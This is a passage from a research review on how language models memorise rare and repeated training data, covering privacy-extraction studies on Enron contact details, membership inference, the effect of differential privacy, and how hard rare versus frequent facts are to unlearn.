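Feldman's theorem covers only the memorisation of labels, which are much shorter than web pages. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extends the theory to the contents of examples. In one of its tasks, each example is a string of bits from one of many clusters. Examples from the same cluster share the same bits at a few positions, and the rest are random. A learner with a single example from a cluster can't tell which bits are shared, so to recognise new members of the cluster it must also retain many of the random ones.

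Their other task is a simplified form of language modelling. Each subpopulation has its own random reference string of d bits. A training example contains the subpopulation's identifier and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point, and the learner must predict the next bit. Test examples may stop earlier in the string, so any bit from the training example could turn out to be the answer. For a single subpopulation without noise, Brown and colleagues prove that the model must contain at least

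((d + 1)/2) × (1 − h(2x)) bits

of information about its training example. The first factor is the average length of an example, x is the model's error above the lowest achievable, and h is the binary entropy function, which runs from 0 for a certain outcome to 1 for a fair coin toss. A model within one percentage point of the best possible error must therefore hold about 86 per cent of an average example.

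These results concern the information in a model, which an attacker may or may not be able to extract. To test whether one could, Brown and colleagues trained simple classifiers on synthetic data from the cluster task and tried to reconstruct the singletons by querying the classifiers. They recovered more than 97 per cent of the bits on average.

Their proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, which describes text poorly. For example, an employee's email address often follows from their name and their colleagues' addresses, so a model may not need to store it separately. The need to memorise also falls as the dataset grows, because a large enough sample from a fixed set of subpopulations includes more than one example of each. It falls less for web text, because under Heaps' law a growing collection keeps adding new items.

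### What differential privacy costs

Differential privacy formally limits the influence of any one training example. Replacing one example can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small amount δ. A high memorisation score means that one example has a large influence, so strict differential privacy rules out high scores.

Feldman shows that a private model's chance of labelling a singleton correctly is at most e^ε times the chance that the best guess without that example is right, plus δ. With ten equally likely labels, ε = 1 and a negligible δ, this limit is 27 per cent. In the Zipf case above, a model under this limit would have an error at least 5.9 percentage points above the lowest achievable.

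Feldman cites 2017 experiments that show such a gap. Differentially private models reached 98 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and 82.7 per cent on photographed house numbers, while the same models without privacy reached 99.2 and 92.8 per cent. Better techniques may narrow the gap, but the theorem implies that some of it will remain on long-tailed data.

Limiting memorisation can reduce accuracy more for small groups. Feldman compares two groups, each with 5,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and caps every memorisation score at one half. The cap adds about 1.5 percentage points of error for a group with 50,000 examples and about 3.5 points for a group with 10,000. The smaller group has more subpopulations with only one example, so its accuracy depends more on memorisation.

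Differential privacy gives strong protection to unpredictable details that occur in only one training example. A blind guess at a phone number with seven random digits has a one in ten million chance of being right. Even at ε = 8, a loose setting, the chance that the model outputs the right number is at most about 0.03 per cent, ignoring δ. If two training examples contain the number, the effective ε doubles to 16 and the bound rises to 89 per cent. An employee whose number appears below 500 emails therefore gets no useful protection unless the developer treats all those emails as a single example.

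Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, criticise current methods for not separating valid but atypical examples from noise. They argue that a privacy mechanism that stops a model memorising noise also discards atypical examples that a fair model needs. By Feldman's argument, seeing an example only once isn't enough to tell which kind it is, so a method that separates them must use other evidence. One measure in their survey is how much differently trained models disagree about an example, because they are thought to disagree less about valid rare examples than about outliers.

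### Evidence from classifiers

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. The memorised images were a mix of mislabelled pictures, outliers and correctly labelled but unusual ones. Removing them from the training data reduced accuracy, and some individual images improved predictions on visually similar test images, as the theory predicts for useful singletons.

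Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, ran a similar test on text, ranking the training examples for three classification tasks by memorisation score. One task was to decide whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. On average, 23 per cent of the phrases in negative sentences were positive, compared with 36 per cent in the tenth of those sentences with the highest scores. On all three tasks, removing the most memorised examples reduced test accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

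Zheng and Jiang estimated the scores with influence functions, which approximate the effect of removing an example without retraining. In *SoK*, a review of memorisation research, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) warn that these approximations often agree poorly with retraining in deep networks. The accuracy result is less vulnerable to this problem because it comes from measured test performance. The sentiment result shows that the memorised sentences had atypical content, but not that they had fewer copies than the others.

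A singleton may also be useful in combinations, a benefit that Feldman's calculation leaves out. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained small networks to predict the sum of three images' labels. Most of the images were handwritten digits. Ten were characters from a different collection, labelled 0 to 9, and each occurred once in the training data. The test examples put two of these characters in the same sum, which no training example had done.

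One network processed each image separately before combining the results. Its test loss was 0.14 when it memorised the training data and 0.64 when strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, prevented memorisation. A network that mixed the three images from the first layer failed in both conditions, with a loss of about 23, so the benefit of memorisation depended on the architecture. Weight decay may also have harmed the first network in ways unrelated to memorisation. Zhou and colleagues also prove that, in linear models, features seen once can contribute to correct predictions when they appear in new combinations.

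If large language models gain in the same way, a fact seen once is more useful to them than its frequency suggests. The same ability could threaten privacy if, for example, a model combined a person's employer from one page with the employer's address from another.

### Do language models fit the theory?

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) adapted Feldman's score to language models in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. Their score for a document is the difference in next-token accuracy on that document between models trained with it and models trained without it. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents.

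In a collection of news articles, a notice written in all capitals scored 0.65 and a report on a student's suspension scored 0.28. Two near-identical articles about stock options, produced from a template, scored about 0.04. Templated articles score low partly by definition, because the models can learn a template from its other copies. Unusual content raises the score only up to a point. The hardest documents, many of them badly formatted or in foreign languages, also scored low because the models couldn't learn them well even when they were in the training data.

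These models were trained on their data 60 times over, far more than is usual for large models. The experiment shows that a language model can depend on a single document, but not that it can do so after seeing the document only once.

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) rejects the comparison with classifiers, stating that the texts language models memorise are "neither long-tail nor noisy". Its evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open models trained on The Pile. Of the sampled sequences that the 6.9-billion-parameter version had apparently memorised, 94 per cent occurred at least once in every five million training examples.

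Huang and colleagues inspected the remaining 6 per cent by hand and found no clear case of memorisation from one occurrence. Just over half were templates whose variable parts were usually in the prompt. Another fifth were variants of other texts with different spacing or punctuation, which an exact count misses. The rest followed predictable patterns, such as ordered numbers. In some cases, the model could already produce the sequence before seeing it in training.

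Huang and colleagues also inserted new passages into one batch of continued training. With 128 examples per batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could, at its peak, reproduce an average of about 12 tokens in a row. Larger batches reduced this number, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. When they shuffled the tokens of the passages, the number fell to about five.

This is a serious objection to using Feldman's theory to explain verbatim recall, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem quantifies the extra error a model makes if it doesn't memorise examples it saw only once, and a language model may simply make that error and perform worse on rare material. Memorisation scores also measure something different from verbatim recall. Training on a document can improve a model's predictions of that document's words, and so give the document a high memorisation score,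 even if the model can't recite a long passage from it.

Neither kind of evidence shows whether a model keeps a short identifier it saw only once. A phone number may take up fewer than 12 tokens, so a model that can't recite long passages may still have stored the number. But Huang and colleagues' results don't show that a number survives a single exposure. Their model reproduced the longest runs of inserted text 25 to 100 training steps after the insertion, and it had already trained for 80,000 steps before the experiment began.

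*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr et al., 2024) examines which parts of a small model, GPT-Neo, matter most when it recites memorised paragraphs. One was an attention head, a component that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. This head mainly attended to the tokens that are rarest in the corpus as a whole, which can look like further support for the long-tail hypothesis.

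A rare text doesn't have to contain rare tokens. A private message that exists only once may consist entirely of common words, and even a unique phone number consists of common tokens. Rare tokens can also appear in widely copied text, such as an unusual name in a software licence copied into a million files.

Rare tokens may serve as cues that help a model continue a passage it has stored. An uncommon surname beside a phone number could act as such a cue, whether the number appears on one page or at the bottom of 500 emails. But rare tokens don't seem to be enough to make a model store the passage. Huang and colleagues tested this by repeatedly training models on normal and shuffled passages. All but one of the models memorised the normal passages more easily, even though the shuffled ones were full of unusual token sequences.

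## How often must a detail appear before a model can repeat it?

The number of copies needed before a model is likely to repeat a detail depends on the size of the model, the amount of other training text, when in training the copies appear, and how much the person asking already knows. In most experiments, models almost never reproduce a detail that appears once and often reproduce one that appears dozens or hundreds of times. The low rate for details that appear once is a difficulty for the long-tail hypothesis, because a detail has to be in the model before it can outlast unlearning. But a large corpus contains so many rare details that even a very low rate of recovery could expose many people.

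### Repetition in ordinary training data

Two studies from 2022 measured the effect of repetition in different ways. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues prompted GPT-Neo models with text from The Pile, the dataset the models were trained on. The models ranged from 125 million to 6 billion parameters (weights). The researchers grouped sequences into narrow ranges by how many copies the dataset contained, up to about 900, then took 1,000 sequences from each range and tested whether a model could complete the last 50 tokens exactly.

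Each doubling of the duplicate count added roughly the same number of percentage points to the share of successful continuations. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 points. Guessing explains little of this, since GPT-2, which had trained on different data, completed about 6 per cent of the sequences, against 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

The texts that the largest model reproduced despite few copies were mostly easy to complete. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) confirms the logarithmic trend and adds that, among texts with few copies, models memorise structurally complex ones less often, at least when the test is exact repetition.

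Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel let models generate text freely and counted how often each training sequence appeared in the output. A sequence with ten copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. If output were proportional to the number of copies, it would have appeared only ten times as often.

Over that range, regeneration grew roughly with the cube of the duplicate count. Under Zipf's law with s = 1, the number of items with exactly n copies falls roughly as 1/n², so the total regeneration from all items with n copies grows roughly in proportion to n. Until the growth levels off, most of the training text in a model's free output comes from the most repeated items, even though there are few of them.

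The number of passes through the data matters too. In the same study, doubling it roughly tripled regeneration at every duplicate count. This may help explain how GPT-2, after about twelve passes, could output contact details that appeared on only a few web pages.

Deduplicating the training data greatly reduced copying. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel drew a million samples from each of two models, one trained on C4 and one on a version of C4 without repeated passages. The first model's samples contained 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from the training data, and the second's contained 68,090, about 21 times fewer. Overlapping sequences inflate both counts, as they did the counts of copied text, but they can't explain such a large difference.

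Carlini and colleagues found a limit to this benefit when they prompted the same two models with training text. Deduplication cut the share of sequences the model could complete from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent among those with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, but it made no difference for those with more than about 100. They suspect that deduplication had missed near-copies.

A model can complete a text even after every exact copy has been removed from its training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) took 1,000 sequences that an intermediate version of OLMo-2-1B had memorised, removed every exact occurrence from the training data and trained a new model. The new model still completed a significant fraction of them. Many of the texts that OLMo-2-1B memorises are software licences, which circulate in many slightly different versions. So some texts would remain recoverable even after perfect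 unlearning.

### The Hubble experiments

Heavily duplicated text differs from other text in more than its number of copies. In tests of another model family, T5, Carlini and colleagues found that the models completed sequences with around 140 copies more easily than sequences with around 180, because many of the less repeated sequences were mostly blank space. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers have to randomly assign how often each text appears.

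Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this for full pretraining runs in *Hubble*. They trained eight core models in four pairs, one for each combination of model size (1 billion or 8 billion parameters) and corpus size (100 billion or 500 billion tokens). In each pair, the standard model trained on filtered web text, and the perturbed model trained on the same text with extra documents inserted.

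The insertions included book passages, biographies, chat logs and exam questions. Wei and colleagues randomly chose whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for the smaller collections. They first removed 7,540 web documents that matched the insertions, to keep the counts accurate. The copies together made up 0.08 per cent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 per cent of the larger one. The texts with zero copies show how well a perturbed model can guess material of the same kind.

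Their most sensitive test was membership inference, in which an attacker already has a text and tries to tell whether the model trained on it. The simplest method uses the model's loss, which is low when the model gives the text's tokens high probability. The score is the chance that a random text from the training data has a lower loss than a random text from outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. These are the scores for the models trained on 500 billion tokens.

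| Copies | 8B model, biographies | 8B model, book passages | 1B model, biographies | 1B model, book passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Wei and colleagues also tried three other methods and a set of exam questions. Across all of these, the 8B model scored 0.52 to 0.58 with one copy and 0.99 to 1.00 with 64 copies. The 1B model scored 0.67 to 0.95 with 64 copies, so the larger model needed fewer copies.

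A single copy of a text seems to affect the model slightly. The standard 8B model, which had trained on none of these texts, scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on the group that the perturbed model had trained on once. The perturbed model scored slightly higher, but far too low to establish whether a particular person's biography was in the data. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy of a question was also enough to raise average accuracy on three of the inserted question sets.

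The apparent threshold depends on how memorisation is measured. The 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens assigned noticeably higher probability to Wikipedia passages that appeared four times in its training data than to unseen ones, but it was no better at continuing passages word for word until they appeared 16 times.

Corpus size also mattered. With the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less on nearly every task than those trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the whole corpus, and they recommend diluting sensitive data with more text.

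Wei and colleagues kept the number of copies fixed as the corpus grew, but outside the laboratory, a developer who collects five times as many web pages may also collect more copies of the same phone number. The extra pages dilute the number only if few of them contain it. The thresholds can't be applied directly to commercial models either. Meta's Llama 3 models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as in Hubble's larger corpus. That should reduce memorisation, but the biggest commercial models also have many more parameters, which should increase it.

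### Late training and fine-tuning

Memorisation depends on when the copies appear in training, as well as how many there are. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1B models on 100 billion tokens, confining the insertions to one half or one quarter of the run. The model trained on all the copies in the first quarter showed no memorisation of them by the end of the run, while the one trained on them in the last quarter memorised more than a model trained on the same copies throughout.

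In intermediate versions of these models, memorisation of texts with 256 copies rose while copies were still appearing in training, peaked after the last one and then declined. A detail can therefore appear hundreds of times in the training data and still be hard to recover from the finished model.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the memorisation in Pythia-1B happened early in training. This is compatible with Hubble because the study followed only sequences that the Pythia models were known to have memorised, which left out texts that a model had stored early and later lost. Natural copies of a text may also recur throughout training and refresh what the model has stored.

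Models also learn and forget facts during training. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled every passage of English Wikipedia with the entities it mentions, including indirect mentions such as "the team", and then trained models on it. They asked a 1B model the same questions every 20,000 training steps. For each interval, they measured a fact's frequency by counting the passages that mentioned both of its entities.

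The model both learned and forgot frequent facts the most. It forgot 5.2 per cent of facts with more than 1,000 joint mentions, and learned 8 per cent of those with ten or fewer. It forgot more of the frequent facts partly because it had learned more of them, and a model can forget only what it has learned. The model learned the largest share of facts in the final 20,000 steps. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that frequency alone doesn't determine what a model learns and forgets.

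They also found that increasing model size from 170 million to 1 billion parameters improved answers about facts with at least 100 joint mentions, but had little effect on rarer ones. But the larger Hubble model did better even at low duplicate counts. The two suites differ in scale, and answering a question is harder than assigning a familiar text a higher probability. Joint mentions predicted the model's accuracy better than Wikipedia page views did, so studies that use page views to rank facts by frequency call for caution.

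Fine-tuning, the last stage of training, uses a smaller and more specialised dataset, so there is much less text to dilute a detail. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to 75,000 training examples. Each address or number appeared between 1 and 50 times, and each model went through the data three times. They then tested whether the model would repeat an address or number when given the text that came just before it.

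The threshold varied widely among four models of similar size. Llama 3.2 1B output 16 per cent of the details with five copies, 64 per cent of those with ten and 95 per cent of those with 20. Gemma 3 1B output almost none of those with ten copies and 62 per cent of those with 50. A rule such as "fewer than ten copies is safe" would therefore have protected people's details in Gemma but not in Llama.

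Because each repetition level contained different details, Noor and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 2B on the same 50 details at every level. It output none of them after one copy, 36 per cent after five, 90 per cent after ten and 98 per cent after 50. This is unusually direct evidence that repetition itself causes the increase. The low threshold fits the Hubble results on dilution and timing, but the fine-tuning also made extraction easier by teaching the models to output personal details.

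Differentially private training with ε = 5 stopped all the extraction attempts, even for details that appeared 50 times. The formal guarantee can't explain this, because 50 copies raise the effective ε to 250, which permits almost any leak. The protection may therefore fail against a stronger attack. The training also reduced Llama's accuracy from 79 to 47 per cent on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

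### How much the person asking already knows

A model may produce a detail in response to one prompt and not another. Wei and colleagues showed this with the Hubble biographies by varying how much of a biography they supplied. Each biography gave a fictional person's nationality, birthplace, birth date, university, occupation, email address and random identifier.

When the prompt supplied the rest of the biography, attacks on the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens were close to 100 per cent accurate at just 16 copies. In some of these tests the model chose from only 10 options, or 15 for email addresses, so random guesses would have been right up to a tenth of the time. Accuracy was far lower when the prompt gave only the person's name, so a stranger who knows only a name is much less likely to get a detail out of the model than someone who already has most of the record.

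The models could pick the random identifier out of a list and write it out after the full text that preceded it. Given only a name, they continued with a generic statement, even though they had stored the identifier. Email addresses were easier to retrieve, and the models could write them out with high accuracy under every kind of prompt.

Carlini and colleagues found a similar effect for passages of text. Their 6-billion-parameter model completed 33 per cent of the test sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65 per cent when given 450. They note that an attacker rarely has an exact prompt that long, so some of this memorisation may never leak in practice. The longer prompt is still the better way to check whether a model has stored a text.

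The wording of the copies also affects which prompts succeed. Wei and colleagues trained extra models on biographies in which every copy used different wording. When the prompt supplied all but one detail, the 8B model chose the right option 89 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent after training on exact copies. But when the prompt gave only the name and the biographies had many copies, rewording improved the 8B model's results. The 1B model could not write out the details at all after training on reworded biographies.

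Counting duplicates can therefore understate the risk. A phone number that appears in 64 different sentences may be easier to get from a model by asking than one that appears in 64 copies of the same page. *FictionalQA* (2025), which tests models on invented facts, reports that models very often learn a fact without memorising any document that states it.

### Real email addresses and phone numbers

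Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tested whether the effect of repetition holds for real people's details. They used the Enron emails, a version of which is in The Pile. They listed 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that appear in both the original emails and The Pile, and counted how often each appears in the training data.

They then prompted seven models trained on The Pile, from 70 million to 6 billion parameters, with a blank email header, a general sentence such as "please send an email to", or the first twelve words of a real training email. They ran each combination of model and prompt three times, for a total of 63 runs of 5,000 outputs each.

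With the general sentences, GPT-Neo 1.3B produced an average of 1,632 different strings per run that looked like email addresses, but checking them against the training data showed that only 27 were on the list. The table shows how many of the listed details appeared in at least one run.

| Occurrences in training data | Email addresses | Recovered | Phone numbers | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
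| 1 | 1,806 | 3 (0.2%) | 564 | 8 (1.4%) |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 (0.3%) | 8,566 | 135 (1.6%) |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 (0.3%) | 4,323 | 64 (1.5%) |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 (0.7%) | 8,238 | 245 (3.0%) |
| 14–49 (phones 14–45) | 13,232 | 335 (2.5%) | 4,146 | 264 (6.4%) |
| 50 or more (phones 46 or more) | 4,422 | 1,191 (26.9%) | 1,425 | 375 (26.3%) |

An email address that occurred at least 50 times was about 160 times as likely to appear in the output as one that occurred once. Many of the frequent addresses probably belong to ordinary employees, because email signatures and quoted replies repeat them. Only 2 per cent of the listed addresses occur once, compared with half under Zipf's law with s = 1.

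The rates combine all 63 runs, so they are higher than the rate for any single model. The most productive combination, GPT-J-6B with real training text, recovered an average of 413 addresses per run, while all runs together recovered 1,843. Larger models leaked more addresses. With the blank header, the average rose from 6 for Pythia-160M to 263 for Pythia-1.4B.

In another respect, the figures are lower bounds. Makhlouf and colleagues point out that they checked only for Enron details, so the figures exclude any others that the models leaked from The Pile. More prompts or larger models might also have recovered more Enron details. About three-quarters of the most frequent addresses never appeared in the output, and these experiments can't show how many of them the models had stored.

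Some of the hits may be guesses. Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge that a model could produce a real email address by following a company's usual pattern of first name, last name and domain. Models could also guess phone numbers, since lines in one office often differ only in the last few digits and the models invented hundreds of numbers per run. The recovery rate for phone numbers is almost flat from one to five occurrences, as it would be if most of those hits were guesses. Enron numbers missing from The Pile would make a good baseline for guessing.

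### Many rare details and a few frequent ones

A frequent detail is much more likely to leak, but rare details are far more numerous in a long-tailed collection. To illustrate how these two effects combine, suppose a million details follow Zipf's law with s = 1, and models reveal them at the same rates as Enron email addresses. One in n of the details occurs at least n times, so about 95,000 of them (1,000,000/6 − 1,000,000/14) occur 6 to 13 times.

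| Occurrences | Details | Recovery rate | Expected recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 0.17% | 830 |
| 2–3 | 250,000 | 0.33% | 820 |
| 4–5 | 83,000 | 0.31% | 260 |
| 6–13 | 95,000 | 0.67% | 640 |
| 14–49 | 51,000 | 2.5% | 1,300 |
| 50 or more | 20,000 | 26.9% | 5,400 |

On these assumptions, 58 per cent of the roughly 9,200 recoveries come from the 2 per cent of details that occur 50 times or more. Details that occur 2 to 49 times account for about 3,000. Half of all details occur only once, and they account for 9 per cent of recoveries, so 830 people would still have such a detail exposed.

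The singleton figure is very uncertain because it rests on three email addresses. A true rate anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.5 per cent could easily produce three hits, and that range would mean between 170 and 2,400 recoveries. The calculation also applies rates from one company's emails to a distribution that those emails don't follow.

At the recovery rates for phone numbers, the same million details would give about 24,000 recoveries, including 7,100 details that appear once and 5,700 that appear 46 times or more. Rare details would then be the larger source of leaks, even though each is still much less likely to leak than a frequent one. But if many of the hits on rare phone numbers were guesses, memorised details that appear only once would contribute much less. The Enron data therefore aren't enough to determine whether most leaked details are frequent or rare.

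### When an attempt at extraction fails

Failure to extract a detail shows only that the prompts and samples tried did not produce it. If a model outputs a phone number once in every million responses to a blank email header, a test of 315,000 responses, as many as in the whole Enron study, would have a 73 per cent chance of missing it. A prompt that contains the rest of the person's contact page might retrieve it immediately.

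Exact matching also misses partial recall. According to *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026), Pythia-6.9B repeated 3.28 per cent of the tested phone numbers in full but gave the correct area code for 19.67 per cent. The model may have inferred some of the area codes from a city in the prompt. A partly correct number still narrows the search for someone trying to find the full number.

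Membership inference can detect traces that extraction misses, but an average score can hide a few badly exposed people. If a model had perfectly memorised 1 per cent of 500,000 singletons, or 5,000 details, and retained nothing of the others, the average score would be 0.505, barely above chance.

Membership scores also don't reliably identify which details are exposed. Noor and colleagues used the scores to predict which details from the fine-tuning data the model would output. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the loss-based score reached 0.69, and a more elaborate method reached only 0.54.

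Still, in Hubble, an attacker who had the whole text could barely tell whether it had appeared in the training data once or not at all. This is strong evidence that most texts seen once in pretraining leave little behind. It would be wrong to assume that a model has stored every phone number in its training data, or that a particular number is absent because one test did not find it.

An unlearning experiment therefore has to use the same prompts before and after unlearning. If the model couldn't produce a phone number before, its failure to do so afterwards isn't evidence that unlearning removed it. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing only details that the model could produce beforehand. But the model will have learned only a small minority of rare details, and these may respond to unlearning differently from the rest.

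## Are rare facts harder or easier to unlearn than frequent ones?

In the best-controlled experiment so far, frequently repeated facts were harder to unlearn than less repeated ones, the opposite of what the long-tail hypothesis predicts. Researchers who tested real facts mostly report the same conclusion, but some of their own results contradict it. Part of the confusion is that researchers use "harder" to mean either that more of the targeted content remains after unlearning or that removing it does more damage to other knowledge. Almost none of the "rare" facts in these tests are as rare as a phone number on a single web page.

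### Invented biographies

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 10,000 invented people, which let them control how often each fact appeared. The models used the GPT-2 design and had 20 million to 210 million parameters. Each biography gave a birthday, birth city, university, subject studied, employer and employer's city. About 1,670 people had ten biographies each, and another group of the same size had one each. Training went through the data 100 times, so even the "low-count" biographies appeared at least 100 times.

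The models also trained on questions and answers about half of the people, which taught them to answer questions about the rest. By the end of training, they scored about 80 per cent on questions about each of the high-count and low-count groups, and they completed biographies almost perfectly. Because the two groups started level, better initial knowledge of one group can't explain any later difference between them.

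Krishnan and colleagues then unlearned one attribute at a time, such as the employer, using only the questions and answers. They tested the model by asking the questions and by giving it the start of a biography to see whether it filled in the attribute. After gradient ascent on the smallest model, ROUGE-L on the questions fell below 0.2 for both groups. Biography completion stayed about 20 points higher for the high-count group, an effect of frequency that the questions alone would not have revealed.

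The gap appeared at every model size. Larger models also lost the answers to the questions but kept more of the biographies, so the question test was more misleading for them.

SimNPO, a variant of NPO, gave the same pattern. It drops the comparison with the original model, and with the settings used here its forget term is

L_forget = (2/β) · average of log(1 + p^(β/n)) over the forget set

where n is the number of tokens in the answer. Krishnan and colleagues set β to 0.1. For a three-token answer, the push on log p then weakens by only about 8 per cent as p falls from nearly 1 to 0.01. SimNPO therefore behaved much like gradient ascent in this experiment, and the agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated methods would be.

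Refusal training was the exception. It produced no frequency gap because it removed hardly anything, and biography completion never fell below 98 per cent for either group. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models, which had never seen the phrase "I don't know" in training, simply memorised it as the reply to the targeted questions.

The two groups differed in variety of wording as well as repetition. Krishnan and colleagues wrote the ten biographies of a high-count person from newly drawn sentence templates, while a low-count person had a single text. They also drew new templates for the completion test. The models had therefore seen the high-count facts in varied wording, which may have made those facts harder to unlearn. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) argues more broadly that how training text presents a fact may affect how hard the fact is to remove.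 The 20-point gap may not apply to a phone number that appears 500 times in identical email signatures.

### Real facts with known counts

Krishnan and colleagues repeated the comparison on OLMo-7B, whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. They counted how often the two entities in each fact appeared within 200 tokens of each other and sorted the facts by count into three equal groups. They then unlearned up to 100 facts from the top or bottom group, using the middle group as the retain set.

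| Questions | Median count, low group | Median count, high group |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 |
| Mixed facts from Wikipedia | 226 | 185,913 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 |

They measured recall with reworded questions and with a true-or-false test, in which they showed the model a question with its correct answer and compared the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". They report that, for the same loss of general ability, recall on the reworded questions fell less for the high-count facts than for the low-count ones. Where it did fall as far, the true-or-false score stayed above 99 per cent.

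That last figure is less striking than it looks because every pair in the test was correct, so a model that tended to answer "True" would score well even if it stored none of the facts. But this bias should affect both groups equally, so the difference between them is still informative.

The evidence is weakest for books. In their plot captions, Krishnan and colleagues report an advantage for low-count books on only one of the two measures under gradient ascent, only the other under refusal training, and neither under SimNPO. The counts for books are also less reliable. For example, the fact that William Shakespeare wrote "The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice" is classed as low-count, with a count of 128. Most writers call the play *Othello*, so the fact must appear far more often than that.

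In OLMo, unlike in the small models, refusal training affected low-count capitals more than high-count ones. OLMo had already been trained to follow instructions, and probably on similar refusals, which would fit Krishnan and colleagues' explanation for their exception.

### Popular facts before and after fine-tuning

Two benchmarks from 2026 use popularity instead of counts. DUET, from *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026), has 28,600 questions built from Wikidata and ranks facts by the number of Wikipedia links to their two entities. UNLamb, from *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk and colleagues, 2026), ranks 11,600 questions by page views. Both papers conclude that popular facts are harder to unlearn.

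With DUET, researchers can compare a pretrained model with the same model after fine-tuning on the benchmark's questions and answers. The main experiment uses Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B and questions about cities, with the 482 most popular and the 482 least popular facts as separate forget sets. Borisiuk and colleagues scored answers by ROUGE-L and had another language model judge whether each answer agreed with the reference.

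| Model | Facts | Score | Before | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Rare | ROUGE-L | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Pretrained | Popular | ROUGE-L | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Pretrained | Rare | Judge | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Pretrained | Popular | Judge | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuned | Rare | ROUGE-L | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
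| Fine-tuned | Popular | ROUGE-L | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Fine-tuned | Rare | Judge | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuned | Popular | Judge | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

In the pretrained model, popular facts were clearly more resistant to unlearning. Their ROUGE-L scores rose under all three methods. In the February version of the paper, which reported only ROUGE-L, Borisiuk and colleagues took this to mean that unlearning had acted as extra training on familiar facts, and they keep that interpretation in the final version. But the judge's scores, which they added later, fell by 0.10 to 0.12. The simplest reading is that more answers matched the reference wording but fewer were correct. Popular facts still lost only about half as much accuracy as rare ones.

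The result is reversed in the fine-tuned model. Recall of popular facts fell further than recall of rare ones under every method and on both scores, and it ended lower. Popular facts were harder to unlearn there only in that unlearning them caused more collateral damage. NPO lowered ROUGE-L by nearly the same amount for rare facts (0.56) and popular ones (0.57), but recall on the retain set fell by 0.05 when the rare facts were the target and by 0.14 when the popular ones were.

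These models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. When Borisiuk and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the reversal was more extreme. At a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.00004, gradient difference lowered ROUGE-L for popular facts from 1.00 to 0.04 but left rare facts at 0.94. Gradient ascent left popular facts at 0.01 and rare facts at 0.37, while NPO left them at 0.21 and 0.31. The results table has no retain scores, so some of the popular facts may have been lost because the model got worse overall.

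A test with questions from several subjects showed the same pattern. In the fine-tuned model, rare facts were more resistant to unlearning, with ROUGE-L afterwards at 0.65 to 0.67, compared with 0.46 to 0.48 for popular facts. Scores on the retain set were almost identical. In the pretrained model, popular facts were again more resistant. Borisiuk and colleagues say the experiment confirms a general popularity effect, but the direction of that effect depended on whether they had fine-tuned the model.

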